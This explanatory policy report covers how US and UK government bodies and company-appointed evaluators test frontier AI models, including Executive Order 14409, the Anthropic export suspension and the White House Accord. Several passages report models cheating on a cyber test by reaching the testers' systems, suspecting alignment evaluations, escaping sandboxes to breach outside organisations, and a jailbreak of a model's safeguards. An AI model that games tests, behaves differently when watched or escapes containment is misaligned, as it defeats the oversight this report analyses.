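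Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and requested answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the documents about testing agreements, and the block on reports. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director, and whether it would test future ones for propaganda and censorship. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the center in November, officials replied with a general statement about the president's plans for AI.

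### The case for moving closer to the White House

Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support the argument about prominence. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Yet Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

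An independent laboratory protects no one if nobody consults it. If the center's scientists worked near Kratsios, they could at least tell him when an adviser's claim about a model was wrong. Commerce is not an ideal home either, because its mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with delaying a product. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense departments for that reason.

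The danger is that the same people would then choose the tests, receive the results and decide whether anyone else may see them. The White House could get the advice it wants without that control. For instance, the center's director could serve a fixed term, as the head of GAO does, and still brief the president's staff. The center could also be required to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date unless a named official classified it. So far the administration has moved toward closer control without announcing such safeguards or more funding.

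### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute, UK AISI, shows that a government tester can be close to political leaders and still publish. The UK government set it up in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like the American center, it relies on developers' cooperation and has no regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so it isn't strictly independent of the government.

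The UK institute's work is more visible to outsiders. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the American center found. On this public evidence, the British testers have been more useful. The evidence may understate the American contribution, because the center gives developers its results in confidence and some of its tests are classified.

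In July 2026, UK AISI also disclosed that its staff had set up a cyber test wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat. It ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. The institute used an automated monitor to search for other attempts, and warned that its count was a minimum because the monitor could miss some.

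Cheating makes scores hard to interpret because a model may get the right answer by finding the answer key. The American center has published research on this problem. Testers can reduce cheating by reading records of what the model did and by isolating the test from the internet, both of which take staff time.

### Models that suspect a test

Another problem, which a bigger budget would do less to solve, is that models may suspect they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

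Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios in which a model could sabotage its user's work, and it never does. If those scenarios were a fair sample of ordinary use, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage was below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Forty runs without sabotage are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. Even those 40 are uncertain evidence, because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

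The 96% figure does not show that the model was pretending, because it could have behaved just as well without suspecting a test. It might also suspect a test during real work, in which case its behaviour in tests would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real work. Testers most need to know whether a model can tell tests from real work and acts differently when it does.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, developed methods for testing whether AI models attempt to sabotage safety research. They put four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They also examined how readily the models distinguished a test from real use. Making the simulation more realistic, for example by adding the messy files and half-finished code of a real office, should make a test harder to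 recognise, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. If a model builds a working attack on a browser, testers know it has that ability, even if it suspected a test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have held back. If it behaves well throughout a sabotage test, testers still have to work out whether it would behave the same way for a customer.

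## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary government access before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second way for the government to test unreleased models, alongside the testing center's agreements with developers. The NSA leads this second route, which covers only cyber operations. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the route to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the order was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published eleven days before the signing.

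### The four steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the testing process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which doesn't share the lead.

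The agencies first develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then consults CISA and White House officials and decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The order has no other definition of the term, so the public cannot tell how many models qualify each year. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

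In the third step, the developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The public may have to wait longer than these partners. In the fourth step, the developer and the government choose the partners together.

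Section 3 ends with a clause that bars using the section to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The legal site Just Security points out that the order could not have created such a requirement anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. The clause limits only section 3, so agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The government used one of those powers ten days later.

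### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and plans to give it to selected partners on 15 March and to the public on 15 April.

The developer can ask the government whether the model is likely to count as covered. It doesn't have to ask, because the order creates no duty to report a new model. Suppose it asks and the model solves 130 of the NSA's 200 secret tasks, when the threshold is 120. The director then designates the model as a covered frontier model. The developer cannot veto the designation, but the designation creates no obligation under the order.

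On 13 February the government asks for 30 days of access, the maximum. The developer may refuse or offer ten days instead. It agrees to the full period, and the testers find that the model can break into a simulated water company's network in four of 20 attempts. The order does not require the developer to fix the problem or delay the launch.

The government then suggests 15 trusted partners, including banks, water companies and a hospital group. The developer may reject some of them, or skip joint selection and choose its own early customers. In April the developer releases the model to the public.

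If an update two months later makes the model twice as good at breaking into networks, the developer can submit the update too, but section 3 sets no interval or event that would require a second test. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmark, which suggests that they will revise the tests as models improve, but they have no duty to retest models.

### The NSA as tester and customer

Designation also matters for Section 2 of the order, which directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The section also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute the fixes. These tasks could improve security as much as the testing, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies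 on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

On 5 June the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable and operate within the law. It also directs the NSA and others to help companies protect their data centers and AI technology.

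The NSA is therefore judging the dangers of models that it and its sister agencies may want to use. It spies on foreign networks, so a model that is good at breaking into them could be valuable to it. It can still be a good tester, because it probably understands hacking better than any other part of the government and does not profit from a model's sales. But its interest in early access is separate from the public's interest in a safe release. Under the order, access should be subject to requirements on use, which are supposed to be in the framework that the White House has kept private.

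### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

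Officials went through the framework with a group of companies the next day. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

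Most public details come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source (the developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

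The government also encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. Testers then see something close to what customers will get, including its safeguards. But a developer a few weeks from launch has little time to fix a serious problem.

Leaving out open models is harder to justify. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing it beforehand is especially useful. The administration may have decided to start with the most capable models, which are closed. But an American company could still publish the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities without even being invited to have the NSA test it first.

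Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Secrecy favours the companies at the August meeting because they can plan a launch around the rules, while a smaller competitor may not learn that its model is covered until late in development.

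The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. There has been no public sign of its release since.

It is also unclear whether anybody has used the framework. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, is an obvious candidate. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety testing and gave it first to a limited set of organisations. A launch under the framework might look like this, but OpenAI could have done the same on its own initiative.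 The government has not published a list of covered models that would settle the question.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

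According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic told MeriTalk that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In a statement carried by the British radio station LBC, the company said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

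Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the suspension did little to keep this particular ability from foreigners. However, the evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it, and the government has not published its own analysis.

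The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

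### The legal basis

The government never published its order of 12 June or named the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. If the department finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, it can privately tell a company that the activity needs a license. It has often sent these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

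The letter that ended the controls supports this reading. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that Anthropic no longer needed a license for exports, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so an export law could apply to a French engineer in Chicago.

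The private letter was a familiar tool, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Earlier letters dealt with particular buyers, while this one covered every foreigner. It is also debatable whether a power tied to weapons of mass destruction extends to a chatbot that finds software flaws. The government lifted the controls after 18 days without publicly explaining why.

The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. Publishing the reasons for the order would have helped address that suspicion.

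### How voluntary is the process?

The Commerce Department apparently acted under export law, so the suspension did not break the no-licensing clause. But the Center for American Progress calls the suspension "a stark contradiction" of the order, and argues that the administration has created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only".

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for that view. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets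 OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that this was not how it preferred to release models.

OpenAI got permission for a wide release in early July, after the testing center had run more tests and the company had sent technical experts to Washington. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a "green light". No law required OpenAI to wait for permission, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, and refusing to wait would have been a large commercial risk.

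Anthropic's release from the controls also made it harder to distinguish voluntary access from required access. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after the company had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list of commitments includes early government access to models that advance national security capabilities, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The company describes some of these as a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to know what it would have offered without the suspension. It also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

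Section 3 is voluntary in that a developer can decline at each stage without breaching the order. The choice is less voluntary in practice, because a company that declines cannot rule out an export control letter. In some ways this is worse for developers than a licensing law, which would normally set out the criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the current arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

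### The case for the order, and its gaps

The administration says it wants to get the best and most secure technology into use quickly by working with companies and protecting their intellectual property. It credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose burdensome rules. The design reflects these views, with a 30-day limit to keep the delay short and confidentiality to make it safer for a company to hand over its most valuable product. Cooperation can also produce better tests, because a willing developer can explain how the model works and supply a version without safeguards.

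The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refuses to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a valuable target.

The suspension suggests that the largest American companies are unlikely to refuse openly. The narrow criteria are probably a bigger problem, because the order covers only cyber abilities and the framework reportedly leaves out open models. The testing center can examine other dangers under its own agreements, but those are also voluntary.

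How much the short review matters depends on what testers are looking for. Suppose a model produces a particularly dangerous attack once in every 500 attempts, and the testers can complete ten attempts a day. In 30 days they would make 300 attempts, with about a 45% chance of seeing the attack at least once. In 90 days the chance would be about 84%. More computing power would have the same effect as more time, so the government could keep the 30-day limit if it invested enough in testing.

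The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement under which the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, because nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

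This would clearly improve technical quality, and it should be affordable because the centers already work for the government. It would do less for political independence, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and fund the assessors. An assessor that said the NSA had set the threshold too high would be criticising part of its own sponsor.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first. The Center for American Progress gives a political example, in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect without revealing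 anything about the classified tests.

### What outsiders can check

Some secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, for the same reasons as at the testing center. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

Once a model is public, outsiders can still run their own tests, read the developer's safety report, and compare both with the work of the UK AI Security Institute. They may learn from these sources that a model is dangerous, but not how well the government's review worked. If criminals used a new American model to shut down a hospital, the public could not tell whether the developer had never submitted it, the NSA had placed it just below the threshold, the testers had missed the problem, or the testers had found it and been ignored. Each of these failures would need a different remedy.

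Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask for classified results, and GAO has staff with security clearances, so either could investigate. For everyone else, the administration could publish the unclassified framework and yearly figures on how many models developers submitted, how many the NSA designated, how long each review lasted and how often the developer changed something as a result. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company a figure referred to, but that is a small drawback, and the figures would not disclose any test questions.

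## The White House Accord and the outside evaluators companies appoint

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to control the risks of their frontier models and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls. Unlike the Commerce Department's testing center or the NSA, these auditors and evaluators are organisations each company chooses.

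Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

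### The incidents before the accord

In the months before the signing, AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers. Developers usually test a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from systems it could damage. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. One OpenAI model was responsible for a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that this model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

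A review shortly before release, like the one under Executive Order 14409, can come too late to prevent such incidents, so somebody has to check the sandbox while the company is still developing and testing the model.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, better tests alone would not have helped, because the people receiving the warnings did not act on them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

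### Four layers of controls

Each company promised to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
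- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent board committee.** A group of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

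Suppose a developer runs 50,000 sandbox tests a month, and an automated monitor correctly flags 40 escape attempts. To check the monitor, the internal team adds 100 fake attempts to the logs, and the monitor catches 93. If real attempts are about as easy to spot as the fake ones, there were about 43 real attempts (40 ÷ 0.93) and the monitor missed about three.

An outside evaluator then adds 100 fake escape attempts that use methods the monitor's designers had not considered. The monitor catches 60. If it catches real attempts at the same rate, there were about 67 of them, and it missed about 27. The board committee sees both results and tells the company to improve the monitor before training its next model.

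The outside evaluator was useful because it did not share the designers' assumptions. But the accord does not require the harder test, so the company could have hired a firm to repeat the internal team's test and then announced that an independent evaluator had confirmed its controls.

The board committee might also be less independent than its name implies. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he has great influence over who sits on its board. The accounting firm EY has started advising directors on the accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, but a director who owes the seat to the chief executive may find that difficult.

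### How the accord compares with a financial audit

The design closely resembles how US public companies check their accounts. Staff follow rules on spending and bookkeeping, and an internal audit team usually tests whether the rules work. An outside accounting firm audits the accounts and reports to a board committee of independent directors. The company pays that firm, so such payment does not by itself make an audit worthless. Financial audits are more credible mainly because of the laws that govern them.

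| | Audit of a US public company's accounts | Outside assessment under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing rules | None named |
| Who chooses the auditor | The board's audit committee, from registered firms | The company, with no required qualifications |
| Frequency | Every year | Not specified |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion goes in the annual report | Not required |
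| Check on the auditor | A national board inspects audit firms | None |
| Penalties | Fines and bans, and prison for fraud | None |

Some of these laws followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the board that inspects audit firms.

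Under the accord, an AI company can still hire the same firm to design its controls and then assess them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives this as an example of a conflict that deserves scrutiny, and points out that the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. These gaps are real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors.

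The lack of a schedule and publication rules matters just as much. A company that commissioned one assessment in 2027 and never repeated it would miss no deadline. Customers will gain little confidence in the technology from a report they cannot read, although the signatories wrote that the four layers would give confidence to both customers and the public.

The companies could have drawn on existing research to fill these gaps. Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They asked who could do the review, what information the reviewer could use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings could affect the company's decisions, and when the review should happen. For each question they gave options ranging from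 minimal to comprehensive. The accord covers only part of the first question, by calling for an independent outsider.

Auditors already have standards for narrower purposes, such as AIUC-1, a framework for auditing AI that the startup AIUC released in 2025. According to Desai, AIUC and the accountants' professional body now offer it together with SOC 2, a common examination of how companies protect data. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. That schedule is a good model for how often to test, but AIUC-1 is designed for AI agents that businesses use, so passing it would not show that a developer trains its next frontier model safely.

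### What would an auditor check?

Writing a standard for frontier models is harder than supplying the details the accord leaves out. An accountant can check a company's stated cash balance against its bank statement, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim that a model will not try to escape human control.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without improving their behaviour elsewhere. Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be open because researchers cannot develop good standards from judgements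 they cannot examine.

This is a strong objection to treating an outside assessment as a seal of approval, but a weaker one to having an assessment. An evaluator can find that a monitor misses 40 of 100 escapes, or that a company skipped a promised test, without a complete theory of AI risk.

### Can anyone enforce the promises?

A company that broke its promise could face action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But the agency or investors would first have to show that the company broke the promise, which is difficult when the promise has no deadline or standard.

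Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times. The accord includes no role for such a board. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much this matters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though it leaves other questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The two views are compatible for now, since companies can test forms of assessment before Congress decides which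 to require. However, the accord provides no way to make a company hire an evaluator, and a company that never hires one will not contribute to that testing.

### How much can an outsider see?

The value of an outside assessment depends heavily on the evaluator's access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can examine the model's internal workings, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers other information about how the company built and uses the model, such as documents, data and internal test results.

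In the sandbox example, an evaluator with black-box access could try to get the model to escape. With white-box access, the evaluator could also look for internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested. But the best evidence might be last month's logs or the account of an engineer who reported an escape and got no reply, and an evaluator would need outside-the-box access to find either.

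*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The paper recommended the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

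Such a scale would make it easier to interpret a company's announcement that it had passed an outside audit. The accord currently treats an audit as an independent assessment whether the evaluators spent three days querying a finished model or three months reading internal records.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Amodei had promised in September to bring in such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the arrangement to both that promise and the accord.

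Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

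Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's own criteria for independence include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic raises doubts about its financial independence, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture is so large that it probably does not depend on this income, but financial auditors would have to treat such a partnership as a serious conflict of interest.

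Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Their working conditions may be similar, but a bank examiner can require changes, while METR can only look, advise and publish.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

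Gyges is right about authority. The social ties are also a problem, because it is harder to write a damaging report about a friend's work. But a strict ban would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, since they often come from the same small field. METR could sensibly compromise by keeping staff with close ties to Anthropic off its assessments of Anthropic and publishing how it handles such cases.

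Access also has limited value if the evaluators' methods are poor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face suffered one of the summer's breaches and has since held early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

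### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four embedded assessors. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

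The four questions about independence from the start of this reference give the following picture of the two companies' arrangements.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | Anthropic chose METR, which took no payment for its autumn assessment | OpenAI chose all four |
| Whom do they report to? | Their own organisation | Their own organisations |
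| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | What each agreed scope allows |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

Anthropic's terms are better on access and publication, at least on paper. An assessor with a narrow scope can miss a problem even if its work is excellent. One that OpenAI had asked to study deception, for example, might never see the sandbox logs. OpenAI's main advantage is having four assessors with different methods, so if METR misses a problem, Apollo or Goodfire might find it.

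Delaying publication can be reasonable, because publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. But a delay can also make a finding useless. Suppose an assessor discovers on 1 March that a model can escape its sandbox, and the company plans to release the model on 15 March. If the company asks for a 30-day delay and the assessor agrees, customers won't see the finding until about two weeks after the launch. The assessor could refuse, but it might worry about losing access next time. A better rule would allow delays only until the company had fixed the flaw or released the model, whichever came first.

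The main weakness of the accord's external layer is that both companies chose their own evaluators. METR takes no fee, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because its reputation depends partly on access to the leading developers. Competitors' interests can also matter. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A neutral body could reduce these conflicts by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from a fund to which all the developers contribute.

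### METR's November findings

METR published its first major results from this kind of access on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find and fix problems.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

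The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower.

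Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this project Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The difference may be because the work had begun in August.

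Anthropic had a legitimate reason for secrecy, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would have worsened the problem METR was studying. But outside researchers cannot repeat METR's analysis or interpret the redacted evidence themselves, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing secrets.

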